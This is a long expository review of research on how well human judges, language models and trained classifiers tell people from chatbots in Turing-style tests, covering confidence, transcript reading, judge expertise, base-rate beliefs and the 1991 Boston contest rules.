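Signal detection theory predicts that if judges are surer when one witness seems much more human than the other, their confident verdicts will be right more often than their hesitant ones when d' is positive. When d' is negative, their most confident verdicts will be right least often. With a d' of −0.87, the 40% of verdicts that judges felt surest about would be right only about 13% of the time, and the other 60% about 36% of the time. Judges who were guessing would show no such pattern, so confidence ratings could help researchers distinguish guessing from misreading the witnesses.

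The available results fit this only in part. In the 2024 experiment, more confident judges were more accurate about ELIZA. This relationship was weaker for the language models and reversed for real people, so judges who mistook a person for a machine tended to be more confident than those who judged correctly. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, which covers the earlier public test, reports that confidence went with accuracy for machines but was unrelated to it for people. Rathi and colleagues found that among readers of finished conversations, higher confidence went with slightly lower accuracy.

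Perhaps one strange reply can convince a judge that a witness is a machine, but no reply can prove that a witness is human when machines also write well. If so, judges would be most confident in their "machine" verdicts, including when they mistake a person for a machine. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Judges can have some sense of whether they are right. In 30 games of *Who are you?*, judges had to tell a particular person from an impersonator. Those who succeeded were 86% confident on average, and those who failed were 72% confident. The difference was statistically significant, though the sample was small and several of the successful judges gave the maximum rating. If the ratings are read as probabilities, both groups were still too confident. Confidence averaged 80% over all 30 games, but judges were right in 57% of them.

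Judges' self-assessments matched their accuracy less consistently in the five-minute games. Undergraduates who thought they had judged well had been more accurate, but Jones and Bergen found no such relationship among the online participants.

Finnish judges who had looked for signs of a personal self in at least one round were less confident in their final verdicts than those who never had, even though those signs led to more right answers than wrong ones. Judges also grew more confident over the game, with little gain in accuracy. They were undecided in 24% of the individual rounds but in only 8% of the final verdicts. When they decided, they were right 49% of the time in the rounds and 52% in the final verdicts.

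## Whether the differences are in the text: transcript readers and machine judges

When judges do no better than guessing, the text may contain no usable difference between people and machines, or the judges may have missed one. Researchers can investigate this by giving the same conversations to other judges. If another judge, human or machine, can reliably pick out the person, the text must contain a difference that the first judges missed. If the second judge also fails, there may still be a difference that both missed.

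### Reading a conversation instead of holding one

In 2025, Rathi and colleagues had people read the conversations from the two-party test in which student judges were right 64% of the time. In that test, 111 undergraduates played 616 games of up to five minutes each. The machine was either ELIZA or GPT-4o with one of nine prompts. Fifty people from the same student population then read 50 transcripts each and gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason, as the live judges had. They gave 2,500 verdicts in all, about four per conversation. The researchers ran half of the live games, then half of the readings, then the rest of each, so that a difference in timing could not explain the results.

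Transcript judges couldn't choose the questions or see how quickly replies arrived, yet they were right 60% of the time. That was four percentage points less often than live judges, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.39). They recognised people about as often as live judges did (73% against 71%) but machines less often (53% against 60%), so their d' was lower (0.69 against 0.81). The experiment can't rule out a larger effect, because its result is compatible with live judges being anywhere from roughly 13 points better to 5 points worse.

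The table shows how transcript judges rated the four machines that appeared most often. Each d' compares that machine with the people.

| Witness | Transcript judges called it human | d' |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to write informally and make mistakes | 84% | −0.38 |
| People | 73% | – |
| GPT-4o, told to be sarcastic and moody | 64% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, told only to persuade the judge that it was human | 30% | 1.14 |
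| ELIZA | 12% | 1.79 |

Transcript judges, like the live judges, picked the informal version of GPT-4o as human more often than they picked real people. Carelessness can't explain this, since the same transcript judges correctly identified ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time.

Transcript judges agreed with the live verdict 68% of the time. Given each group's accuracy, the transcript judges must have been wrong in about 61% of the cases where the live judge was wrong, but in only 28% of those where the live judge was right. Conversations that misled the live judge also tended to mislead the transcript judges, which means that many of the mistakes came from something in the text.

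Asking questions may still help, since people who read a transcript also benefit from any good questions the live judge asked. Rathi and colleagues suggest that live judges may not have known which questions would expose a machine, or that the model could handle whatever they asked. In either case, a judge would lose little by reading somebody else's conversation.

### Why readers did worse in 2024

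A year earlier, Rathi and colleagues had found a much bigger gap, with live judges right 64.8% of the time and transcript judges 48.6%. But the two groups came from different populations, which may have caused the gap instead of the transcript format. When both groups came from the same population in 2025, live accuracy hardly changed and most of the gap disappeared. Agreement between transcript judges and live judges rose from 55% to 68%.

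People with similar backgrounds may share ideas about how humans and AI systems write. A student who reads another student's conversation may therefore find the questions they would have asked. The change of population is the most likely explanation, but not the only possible one, because the 2025 experiment also used a newer model as the machine.

The 2024 transcripts contained differences that could help tell people from machines. Two statistical detectors, programs that look for numerical patterns in wording, were right 62% and 69% of the time. The researchers chose each detector's cut-off using the same transcripts, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. GPT-4 was right only 36% of the time when asked to judge.

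### Language models asked for a verdict

GPT-4o read the 2025 transcripts with almost the same instructions as the students. Rathi and colleagues conclude from its 49% accuracy that it was less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines. Its d' of 0.73 doesn't obviously support this, because it was slightly higher than the transcript judges' 0.69.

Much of GPT-4o's ability to tell people from machines may have come from recognising ELIZA, which it did 84% of the time. If ELIZA was the witness in a fifth of the games with machines, GPT-4o caught only about 10% of the language models and called 8% of people machines, while the students who read transcripts caught about 44% of the language models and called 27% of people machines. The students would then be clearly better at telling language models from people, which is the harder part of the task.

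The reasons GPT-4o gave suggest why it did badly. It was much more likely than people to cite politeness and perfect grammar as signs of a machine, and an informal tone or humour as signs of a human. It called the informal version of GPT-4o human 95% of the time.

Newer models do better at picking out the human. Hager and colleagues tested various programs on their 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The table shows some of the results. The human figure comes from the judges who held the conversations, not from people who read them afterwards.

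| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text | 89% |
| DistilBERT, a small language model trained on labelled pairs | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% |
| Live human judges | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 48% |
| DetectGPT, an open-source detector | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% |

GPT-3.5 did significantly worse than guessing, so it must have detected a real difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out after the models they were judging, and Hager and colleagues point out that these two judges' training data may have included text from those models. The two might do less well against models of their own generation.

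Giving the machine a persona prompt misled language models much as it misled people. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 96% of pairs when the machine had no persona and 59% when it had one. The live human judges were right in 69% and 40%, so they fell below chance on the persona pairs while Opus stayed above it.

Chatbots did far worse in a study where they asked their own questions. *When machines judge humanness* describes 238 tests in which seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked a hidden person or language model up to ten questions. They correctly identified a machine only three times. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, gives the figure as three in 98 tests, where 98 is probably the number of tests with a hidden machine.

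A bias towards "human" could explain the low count by itself, but the chatbots also gave the machines a higher average probability of being human (0.88) than the people (0.78), a significant difference. They seem to have shared the human tendency to find a language model more convincing than a person. They asked most often about emotions, memory and behaviour, and the reasons they gave were most often about whether the witness's personality and emotions seemed authentic. Questions about human experiences had also worked poorly for Jones and Bergen's human judges.

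Several differences could explain why these chatbots did so much worse than the best models in Hager and colleagues' study. They were older, they had to rely on their own questions, and they judged one witness at a time, so they could call every witness human. Researchers could test which difference matters most by giving the same models both tasks.

Machine judges may also lack information that people have. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a live game in which middle-school pupils tried to spot AI players. Language models that read the record of each game did better than guessing but much worse than people. The models had only the text, which left out physical signals that could have helped.

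### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

A chatbot asked whether a person or a machine wrote a text has to rely on what it has already learned about how each writes. A trained classifier is a program that learns from many examples labeled with the correct answers. If it succeeds on new examples, the text contains a difference, though a person without those answers might have no way of knowing which features to look for.

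Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, compared the two approaches in 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The tests covered six tasks, three with language and three with images. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, people in the conversation task read exchanges of up to 24 messages and judged whether the participants were human.

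| Judge of conversations | Humans recognised | Machines recognised | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 47% | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT, shown one labelled example | 59% | 56% | 0.38 |
| Trained classifier | 65% | 67% | 0.83 |

The classifier did best even though it saw only one sentence at a time. ChatGPT did poorly when its prompt contained no example, but with one labelled conversation it did about as well as the human judges.

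The classifier's advantage over people depended on its training. When Zhang and colleagues gave it only as many examples as people received in a short practice round, it did about as well as people on conversations. It did slightly worse than people when tested on programs other than those it was trained on, though people still had the advantage of seeing whole conversations.

*Beyond pass or fail* offers clearer evidence that people miss differences that are in the text. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify the machine by its errors of understanding. More than 3,800 people then judged one pair of answers each. The researchers also trained a classifier on 12 features that judges had mentioned in their explanations, such as length, punctuation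 and typing errors.

The classifier separated people's answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. The human judges' sensitivity corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 75% against GPT-4 and 60% against GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were somewhat harder to tell from people's, but the text still contained most of the distinguishing information, and the human judges used less of it. When GPT-5 was the judge, without any labelled examples, it was right in about 85% to 90% of cases.

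GPT-5's explanations matched its verdicts less well than the human judges' explanations matched theirs. For example, GPT-5 reported treating greater detail as a sign of a machine, but in its verdicts it treated detail as a sign of a person. A judge can therefore use a difference successfully while wrongly describing how it did so.

The GPT models in *Beyond pass or fail* were not trying to pass as human, so conversations with a persona prompt might be much harder to classify. Hager and colleagues' results suggest that these conversations also contain differences a classifier can use. DistilBERT reached 78% after training, but word frequencies alone were not enough to identify the machines, since a classifier that used only those was right in just 47% of pairs.

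GPTZero was even more accurate, and Hager and colleagues did not train it on their transcripts. They say it measures how likely a language model would be to produce each piece of text. Its accuracy stayed about the same whether or not the machine had a persona. Perhaps slang and missing punctuation make a message sound more human without hiding the patterns that GPTZero measures. DetectGPT, which also uses probabilities, did no better than guessing, so this approach doesn't always work.

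GPTZero's results can also be used to check the formula for converting two-party accuracy to three-party accuracy. GPTZero was right 77% of the time when it classified one conversation at a time. Under the formula, an unbiased judge with that accuracy would be right in about 86% of pairs, which is close to GPTZero's 89%.

Watt meant his inverted Turing test to show whether a machine understands minds as people do, so he wanted the machine to match people's mistakes as well as their successes. GPTZero identifies the human more often than people do, but Hager and colleagues doubt that this requires any model of a mind. GPT-4o fails Watt's test for a different reason, which is that it agreed with Rathi and colleagues' human judges less than they agreed with one another (kappa of 0.20 to 0.27, compared with 0.43 to 0.54).

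### Whether longer transcripts help

Judges don't always do better with longer transcripts, even though these give them more evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' conversation task, people became only slightly better at recognising humans and machines as the conversations grew, and the pattern was similar when some were extended to 48 messages. In Rathi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was significantly less accurate on the longer transcripts. Hager and colleagues found no steady trend, with Claude Opus 4.6 right in between 59% and 86% of pairs, depending on the length of the conversation.

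The last two studies can't isolate the effect of extra text, because their live judges could end a game once they had decided. Researchers could isolate it by cutting the same transcripts at different points and randomly assigning the versions to judges.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on a mobile app, where each judge questioned a person and a machine. Judges identified GPT-3.5 correctly every time. Its replies sometimes identified it as an AI program, and differences in reply speed and length may also have helped judges recognize it. Judges made mistakes with a version of Llama 3 without safeguards, but they became better at detecting it as the number of exchanges increased. These judges did much better than the people who read transcripts, but they questioned different machines and had more clues, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of asking questions.

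### Indistinguishable to whom

Whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person depends on the judge. Zhang and colleagues found that human judges called the chatbot Blenderbot human 67% of the time when it talked to another machine, slightly more often than they recognised the people in conversations between two humans (64%). Although Blenderbot was the hardest language model in the conversation task for people to detect, it was the easiest for the trained classifier.

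The result was reversed for ELIZA, a much cruder program than the language models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised it in every pair, but GPTZero was right in only 59% of them. Without those pairs, GPTZero's accuracy rises to about 93%. Hager and colleagues explain that GPTZero detects the statistical patterns of language models, which ELIZA's replies don't have.

To be indistinguishable from people to every possible judge, a machine would have to give the same replies as people, equally often, in the same circumstances. A single judge who reliably tells the two apart disproves this, but no number of failed judges can prove it, because the next one may look at something the others ignored. GPTZero reliably told people from the language models in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, including the models that people picked as the human more often than the real person.

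## Which people make better judges

The detector GPTZero used differences in Jones and Bergen's transcripts that most people had missed, so some people may also be better than others at finding them. A judge might know how the machines work, know the subject or community the witnesses talk about, have practised judging, or have a talent for it. A person can easily have one of these without the others, though writers often call them all expertise. For example, a programmer may never have judged a conversation, and a psychiatrist who has interviewed hundreds of patients may know little about computers.

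### Knowing how machines work

Shieber, a referee at the 1991 contest, said that computer experts could easily have spotted the programs. This is plausible, because those programs had weaknesses that a person could learn about in advance. For example, someone who knows that a program repeats people's words can type nonsense and see whether the program repeats it, as Weintraub suggested doing to his own program.

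Judges have no such simple rule for spotting language models. After the games, Jones and Bergen asked participants how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer consistently predicted accuracy in the five-minute or 15-minute games. Among online participants in the five-minute games, accuracy was related to the judge's gender, how many games they had completed and how intelligent they thought AI was. None of these relationships appeared among the undergraduates, and researchers who check many survey answers will find a few relationships by chance.

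These results are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that knowing about machines helps judges. Participants rated their own knowledge, and people who know little about a subject may not realise it. Each person also judged at most four of the five-minute games, so luck strongly affected individual scores. If judges' true accuracies had a standard deviation of ten percentage points and a strong correlation of 0.5 with knowledge, researchers would typically observe a correlation of only about 0.18 with three or four games per judge. They would find a significant effect in both the undergraduate and the online group about one time in three. The 15-minute games averaged fewer than two per judge, which makes an effect even harder to detect. The surveys make it unlikely that people who consider themselves knowledgeable are nearly always right, but such people could still have a useful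 advantage.

Frequent chatbot use may also mislead people about how machines write. Of the 66 people who registered for the Finnish experiment, 31 used language models at least weekly, 12 of them daily. The researchers had expected this familiarity to help, but many judges took everyday Finnish as a sign of a person, when it usually came from the model. Perhaps they were used to chatbots' usual, rather formal style and had never asked one to write casually. The researchers didn't link the questionnaire answers to the game results, so they couldn't check whether daily users did better.

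*Cultural Competence in Context* attributes these mistakes to outdated ideas about what AI can do. If that is right, judges would benefit from specific knowledge that they update often. For example, knowing how well this year's models write slang would be more useful than knowing how a language model learns from text.

### Psychiatrists, computer scientists and PARRY

In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleague Franklin Hilf compared judges who knew the subject of a conversation with judges who knew about machines. Their program PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient, searched each message for patterns and classed it as hostile, friendly or neutral. An insult raised a number labelled "anger", a threat raised one labelled "fear", and a rise in either also raised "mistrust". The program then used these numbers and the topic to pick a reply from lists of prepared sentences.

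In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…*, Colby and Hilf (1972) had eight psychiatrists each interview the program PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype. They didn't tell the interviewers that one was a program, to avoid irrelevant questions. They then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists and asked which transcript in each pair came from the patient and which from the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right.

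Psychiatrists in 1972 had little experience with computers, so Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right. Together, the two groups were right in 53 of 108 verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 59%. All these verdicts were on interviews by only eight psychiatrists, so different patients or questions might have produced a different result.

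In one pair of interviews, PARRY, the program, told a story that was not obviously stranger than the real patient's. The patient believed that the Hell's Angels, a motorcycle gang, had taken out a contract on his life, and he wanted to fight them with guns and knives. PARRY complained of people staring and of crooked gambling at a racetrack. When the interviewer asked why people stared, it replied, "What about my looks?"

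The pair illustrates the main objection to the experiment, that judges can mistake a program's failures for symptoms. *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) supports this objection with an experiment using a version of PARRY that chose its prepared sentences at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and Colby and Hilf sent the transcripts, each paired with a patient's, to 200 other psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 (49%) picked out the program.

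Psychiatrists in this experiment also rated the replies for symptoms. On average, they gave the random program 4.89 for bizarreness and the patients 2.38, and they saw more disordered thinking in the program too. They evidently noticed the nonsense, but it didn't help them identify the machine. Their training may even have made that harder by giving them a medical explanation for the nonsense.

The random version was the same kind of check as ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's experiments. The psychiatrists failed this check, so their failure to recognise the real PARRY is little evidence that PARRY was a good imitation. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking which witness is the machine was too crude a test.

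The researchers learned more when they mailed pairs of transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and asked them to rate the ordinary version of PARRY and the patients on 12 qualities, such as anger, fear and depression. For failure to understand language, the patients averaged 0.73 and PARRY averaged about 1.5 points higher. PARRY also seemed angrier and more suspicious, while the patients scored twice as high for delusions (3.06 against 1.51). These psychiatrists could therefore detect differences between the program and the patients, even though another group couldn't say which was which.

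The computer scientists' failure doesn't contradict Shieber's remark about the 1991 programs. The scientists had only transcripts, and the interviewers hadn't known that a machine was involved. Colby and Hilf thought the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computing who conducted the interviews themselves. They expected PARRY to fail such a test because of its limited grasp of language. Knowing how a program works may help judges mainly in choosing what to type.

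### Sharing a campus, a sport or a language

In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, undergraduates were right in 61% of games across all six machines and online participants in 47%, a gap of about 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 20). With the persona prompt, chance could explain the difference between the groups against GPT-4.5, but probably not against Llama. One possible explanation for the undergraduates' better results is that members of a community recognise one another by things that outsiders don't know.

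Jones and Bergen suggest that the students benefited from common ground. They could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus, and the hidden human, a fellow student, could answer. The models also had some of this knowledge because their prompts included the current psychology class schedule.

Other explanations are possible, since the two groups also differed in age and in what they received for taking part. The undergraduates were more likely to ask about logic and maths, while the online participants more often asked about emotions or tried to make a witness say something taboo. The two groups' accuracy differed most in games with questions about logic, maths or current events, where knowing the campus gives no obvious advantage. Researchers could test whether common ground matters by having each group judge hidden humans from both groups. If it does, students should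 do better with fellow students than with online participants.

Community knowledge may help judges most when it concerns things people rarely write down. *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) describes a pilot study in which rock climbers tried to tell ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber and could ask anything they thought would expose the machine. ChatGPT passed as a climber in several areas of conversation, but its talk about bodily experience revealed that it wasn't one. According to *Cultural Competence in Context*, it knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

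The climbers' result doesn't show how much their knowledge of climbing helped. People who have never climbed might also find a vague answer about fear unconvincing, which researchers could test by showing them the same answers. This clue may also not help judges identify newer models. In the Finnish experiment, which used a newer model, looking for signs of a body or physical surroundings gave judges no advantage.

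Segersven also worked on the Finnish experiment, and both studies draw on sociological research into how people recognise members of a group. According to this research, an imitator fails when the judge's ability to spot outsiders exceeds the imitator's fluency. The judge therefore needs to belong to an active group whose members share ideas about what a competent member can say. Climbers have a common activity to ask about, whereas Finns share a language but lead very different lives. This might explain why the climbers found a weakness and the Finns didn't, although ChatGPT had also improved between the two studies.

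### Judging a friend

Friends know far more about each other than members of a community usually do. *Who are you?* calls its test the Personal Imitation Game because the judge has to recognise a particular person. The first version had no machine. In ten groups of three people who knew one another well, one person judged while a second talked naturally and a third imitated the second. Each group played three rounds so that everyone judged once. The judges were right 57% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

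Friendship helps the impersonator as well as the judge. Of the three closest groups, one was wrong in every round and the other two were right in every round. But if every judge had a 57% chance of being right, about one group in ten would be wrong every time and about two in ten would be right every time, so luck alone would produce that many extreme results. It is more striking that these were the closest groups, but the researchers noticed this afterwards and treat it only as a pattern. Judges did somewhat worse when the impersonator was closer to the target than the judge was (a correlation of −0.27), but this could also be luck.

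Twenty friends and colleagues who had known the researcher for 2 to 13 years judged rounds with a machine, and 7 of them chose the system over the real person. They were at a disadvantage because they believed that the other player was a friend, so they weren't looking for a machine. The set topics also limited what they could ask, and the researcher was answering two chats at once. When interviewers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

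The interviews suggest that knowing the researcher's past and habits helped some judges. One recognised him because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The system had received the same exchange but didn't make the connection. Others noticed that the system exaggerated the researcher's habits, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting three times. But five of the seven judges who chose the system said they had relied on writing style. Knowing how a friend writes can mislead a judge when the machine has ten years of that friend's messages to copy.

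The experiment had no strangers as judges, so it can't show how much friendship helped. *Who are you?* cites another experiment, the Individual Turing Test, which compared acquaintances with strangers. It used about a decade of a volunteer's private messages, and judges ranked possible replies by how likely it seemed that the volunteer had written them. Current methods of imitating a person failed to convince the volunteer's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. This is good evidence that knowing a person can help, although the judges assessed single replies and couldn't ask questions.

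### Practice without feedback

Jones and Bergen's judges did not improve consistently as they played more games. The number of games was related to accuracy only among online participants in the five-minute games. But nobody judged many games, and participants learned only at the end whether their verdicts were right, so they couldn't tell which of their ideas were wrong as they played.

Judges can still change their approach without feedback. Half of the Finnish judges relied on language style, the sign that misled them most, in their first round. In later rounds, only 28% of verdicts were based on it, but the judges' final verdicts were still no better than guessing. They may have moved away from style because they had run out of things to notice about it, rather than because they had recognised the mistake.

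Feedback might help judges improve. A judge who learned three times in a row that the witness with the typing errors was the machine would have a reason to stop treating typing errors as a sign of a human. Jones and Bergen suggest giving judges practice with feedback and teaching them the approaches that worked best in the study's games. They also suggest rewarding correct verdicts, since some judges may do badly for lack of effort.

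A test of such training would have to assign people at random to practise with or without feedback, then give everyone new games. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 385 games in each group. At least some of these games should use machines and persona prompts that the judges didn't meet in training. Otherwise judges could learn to recognise only one character, such as the introverted young person in Jones and Bergen's prompt. Even training that worked with several characters might need repeating as models change. Practice on single texts, such as essays or product reviews, wouldn't teach judges what to ask, though it could teach them what to notice in a machine's writing.

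### Looking for talented judges

Some people may be better judges without any special knowledge or training. Robert Epstein, who organised the 1991 contest and later failed to spot a bot himself, has since tried to measure this talent. *Toward the search for the perfect blade runner* (Epstein, Bordyug and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test of "humanness sensitivity", defined as the ability to recognise uniquely human characteristics.

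The test has 66 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, including emotions, reasoning, communication and unusual features of the human body. Epstein and colleagues put it online in 2011 and analysed answers from 42,063 people in 88 countries. People did best on questions about human thinking and worst on those about subtle communication. Many also got simple questions about relationships or anatomy wrong.

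Epstein and colleagues checked the scores against what people reported about their own lives. The scores predicted fairly well whether someone had a job, and were more weakly related to other answers, such as how happy or successful people felt. None of these answers involves judging whether a witness is a machine. Epstein and colleagues presume that humanness sensitivity would help with that, but list whether it does among the questions their study raises.

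The test may not pick out good judges. A person with strong general reasoning or good English would probably score well on 66 written questions and might also be more likely to have a job. Some low scores may come from people who clicked at random. Epstein and colleagues found that people who chose "other" for gender or sexual orientation scored lower and rated themselves as less human, possibly in part because random clicking often lands on rare answers. A judge can also know what people are like without knowing how well a machine can describe them. A language model can write fluently about grief or jealousy, so a judge who understands these feelings may be impressed by its answer.

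Giving people the questions before they judge would show whether their scores on them predict accuracy, but measuring each person's accuracy well enough is harder. If judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, ability accounts for only about 14% of the variation in measured accuracy after four games each. For ability to account for 70%, each judge would need about 56 games, which would take nearly five hours at five minutes per game.

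For the same reason, it is too early to conclude that everyone judges about equally well. Jones and Bergen write that accuracy seems relatively uniform across the population, because none of the characteristics they measured predicted it consistently. But people can differ in ways that age, education and chatbot use don't capture. The direct way to find talented judges is to retest high scorers with new witnesses.

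### What lay and expert judges measure

Turing wanted judges who weren't experts on machines, and most experimenters have followed him. A panel of ordinary people shows how often a machine would fool someone like them, which is useful to know if the concern is fraud or fake accounts. But the average can hide a few very good judges. If one person in ten always recognised the machine and everyone else guessed, the panel's accuracy would be 55%. An experiment with a few hundred games would probably not distinguish this from the 50% expected by chance, and the experimenters might wrongly conclude that none of the judges could recognise the machine.

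Researchers who want to know whether anyone can recognise the machine should recruit the best judges they can find. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology. A machine that fools these judges has passed a harder test, but one that they recognise may still fool ordinary people.

Professional credentials are a poor way to choose judges for these tests, as the psychiatrists who judged PARRY showed. Ordinary people can also do very well, as the non-expert judges in New Zealand did against GPT-4-Turbo. Before researchers treat a panel's failure as a failure by experts, they should check that its members can recognise a weaker machine and do better than ordinary people judging the same witnesses.

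## How what judges are told and expect changes their verdicts

Judges start a conversation with some idea of how many machines they will meet and of how machines and people talk. If they are wrong about the number of machines, they set the threshold for answering "human" in the wrong place but can still tell people from machines just as well. Wrong ideas about how machines talk lead them to look for the wrong signs, which lowers sensitivity (d') and can even make it negative.

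### How many machines the judge expects

The students in Rathi and colleagues' two-party test had a d' of 0.81. If a judge with that d' thinks humans and machines are equally likely, the best threshold is halfway between the peaks of the two bell curves. The judge then correctly identifies about 66% of the people and 66% of the machines.

Now suppose that the judge believes 90% of witnesses are human. The odds are nine to one before the conversation starts, so the judge should answer "machine" only if the impression is more than nine times as likely to come from a machine as from a person. The best threshold, measured in standard deviations from the middle of the machines' curve, is

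threshold = d'/2 − ln(believed share of humans / believed share of machines) / d'

where ln is the natural logarithm. With even odds the logarithm is zero and the threshold is about 0.41. With odds of nine to one it is 0.41 − 2.20/0.81, or about −2.3. Only about 1% of machines seem inhuman enough to fall below that, so the judge calls 99% of machines human, along with practically all of the people.

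The table shows what happens at other levels of belief when half of the witnesses are in fact machines. The judge's d' is 0.81 in every row.

| Believed share of humans | Humans called human | Machines called human | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 34% | 66% |
| 60% | 82% | 54% | 64% |
| 70% | 93% | 74% | 59% |
| 80% | 98% | 90% | 54% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

A slightly wrong belief lowers the judge's accuracy only a little, but a very wrong one brings it close to chance. The judge in the last row is reasoning correctly from a false belief. If 90% of the witnesses really were human, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. A false belief also lowers accuracy less when the judge has better evidence. With a d' of 2, the same belief would lower accuracy from 84% to 72%.

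Jones says in UC San Diego's account of the research that people who meet strangers online "should be much less confident" that they are talking to a human. If the judge in the table's last row followed this general warning and moved to even odds, they would call 34% of machines human, down from 99%, but would also mistake 34% of people for machines, up from almost none. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many strangers are machines and which mistake does more harm.

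In a three-party test, the judge's belief about how many strangers are human does not affect which witness they should pick. If the judge thinks that any stranger has a probability p of being human, then before the conversation the chance that the left-hand witness is human and the right-hand one a machine is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is (1 − p)p. These are equal whatever p is, so a judge who knows that there is one of each can pick the witness who seems more human. Jones and Bergen give this as one reason for using the three-party form.

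A judge's belief about how many witnesses are machines stops affecting the verdict only if the judge accepts that each pair contains one human and one machine. At Reading in 2008, the organisers secretly included some pairs of two humans or two programs. A judge who suspected this would have had to go back to guessing how many were machines.

### What judges assume about the numbers

Researchers can test whether judges properly use information about the share of machines by varying the stated share and comparing the verdicts. In *Represented but misread*, language models judged German texts after being told that 20%, 50% or 80% of them came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds that a text came from an AI from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge would multiply its odds for every text by 16. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, changed their odds by less than this, while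 most models trained further to work as assistants changed theirs by more.

No published experiment seems to have done the same with human judges in live conversations. People might react too little or too much, and a result from language models doesn't show which.

The pilot work for that study shows how a badly placed threshold can hide a judge's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 judged short chat messages, some written by students and some by AI models, including itself. Its confidence ratings ranked the AI message as more likely to be AI in 69% to 90% of AI-student pairs, depending on the prompt. Yet it never labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. It behaved much like the judge who believes that 90% of witnesses are human, though nobody knows whether it had that belief.

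People lean towards "human" in some settings and towards "machine" in others. For *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), researchers told participants that some self-descriptions were by users of an online platform and the rest by an AI. Each participant rated 16, half of them AI-written. They marked 53.8% as likely or definitely human. The other 46.2% included "not sure" answers, so the lean towards "human" was stronger with those excluded. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) also found a bias towards "human", especially for social-media posts.

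Judges in Jones and Bergen's first public test leaned the other way, toward answering "machine". *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* suggests that they may have assumed few humans were online, or strongly disliked being deceived. Either would make judges readier to answer "machine". A judge who minds being fooled by a machine twice as much as wrongly calling a person a machine should act as if the odds of facing a machine were twice what they really are. Researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from verdicts alone, but they could ask judges beforehand how many machines they expect.

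Outside a test, people may have no agreed figure for how many bots to expect. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* lists several estimates for Twitter. The company said in 2021 that about 5% of accounts might be spam or false, Elon Musk put the figure as high as 20%, and a scholarly estimate for 2017 was 9% to 15%. The researchers expected people to overestimate how common bots are, and even more so after meeting some in an experiment. If judges in a two-party test react the same way, each machine they recognise will make them more suspicious of the next witness, even if that witness is a person.

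### The rules of the 1991 contest

The organisers of the 1991 contest in Boston told the judges that at least two witnesses were human and at least two were programs. Because of computer failures, exactly two humans took part.

Shieber points out that this made the rule lopsided. Judges had to leave at least two of the eight witnesses on the human side of the line they drew through their rankings. A judge who put one of the two real people on the machine side therefore had to put a program on the human side, making two mistakes. But a judge who mistook a program for a person could still classify both people correctly. Shieber thought the rule might account for one or two of the eight times that judges called a program human.

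Epstein, the contest's organiser, replied that two of the ten judges had ignored the instruction and drawn the line after a single entry. Three of the five judges who thought Joseph Weintraub's winning program was a person had also ranked it above one or both of the real people. Epstein counted two judges who mistook a person for a machine, and said the instruction could have forced a judge to call a program human in only two cases. Shieber answered that those two cases were his point.

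Both men may have overestimated the rule's effect. If the two judges who ignored it called only one witness human, each must have called at least one of the real people a machine. By Epstein's count, no other judge made that mistake, so the rule didn't force anyone's verdict. Shieber counted three judges who took Cynthia Clay for a machine, so at most one of them might have been following the rule. The flaw in the design probably explains little of the programs' success.

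The organisers' ban on "trickery or guile" probably mattered more. They also told judges to respond naturally, as they would to another person, which meant acting as if they already believed the witness was human. These instructions ruled out questions that people would find strange but that a program would handle badly.

Organisers and referees had trouble deciding what the ban covered. One suggestion was to allow anything a judge might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. By that standard, a judge could ask whether Washington had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbox. It would be odd to ask whether there were many marmosets in Washington, but fine to ask whether there were many in the Washington zoo.

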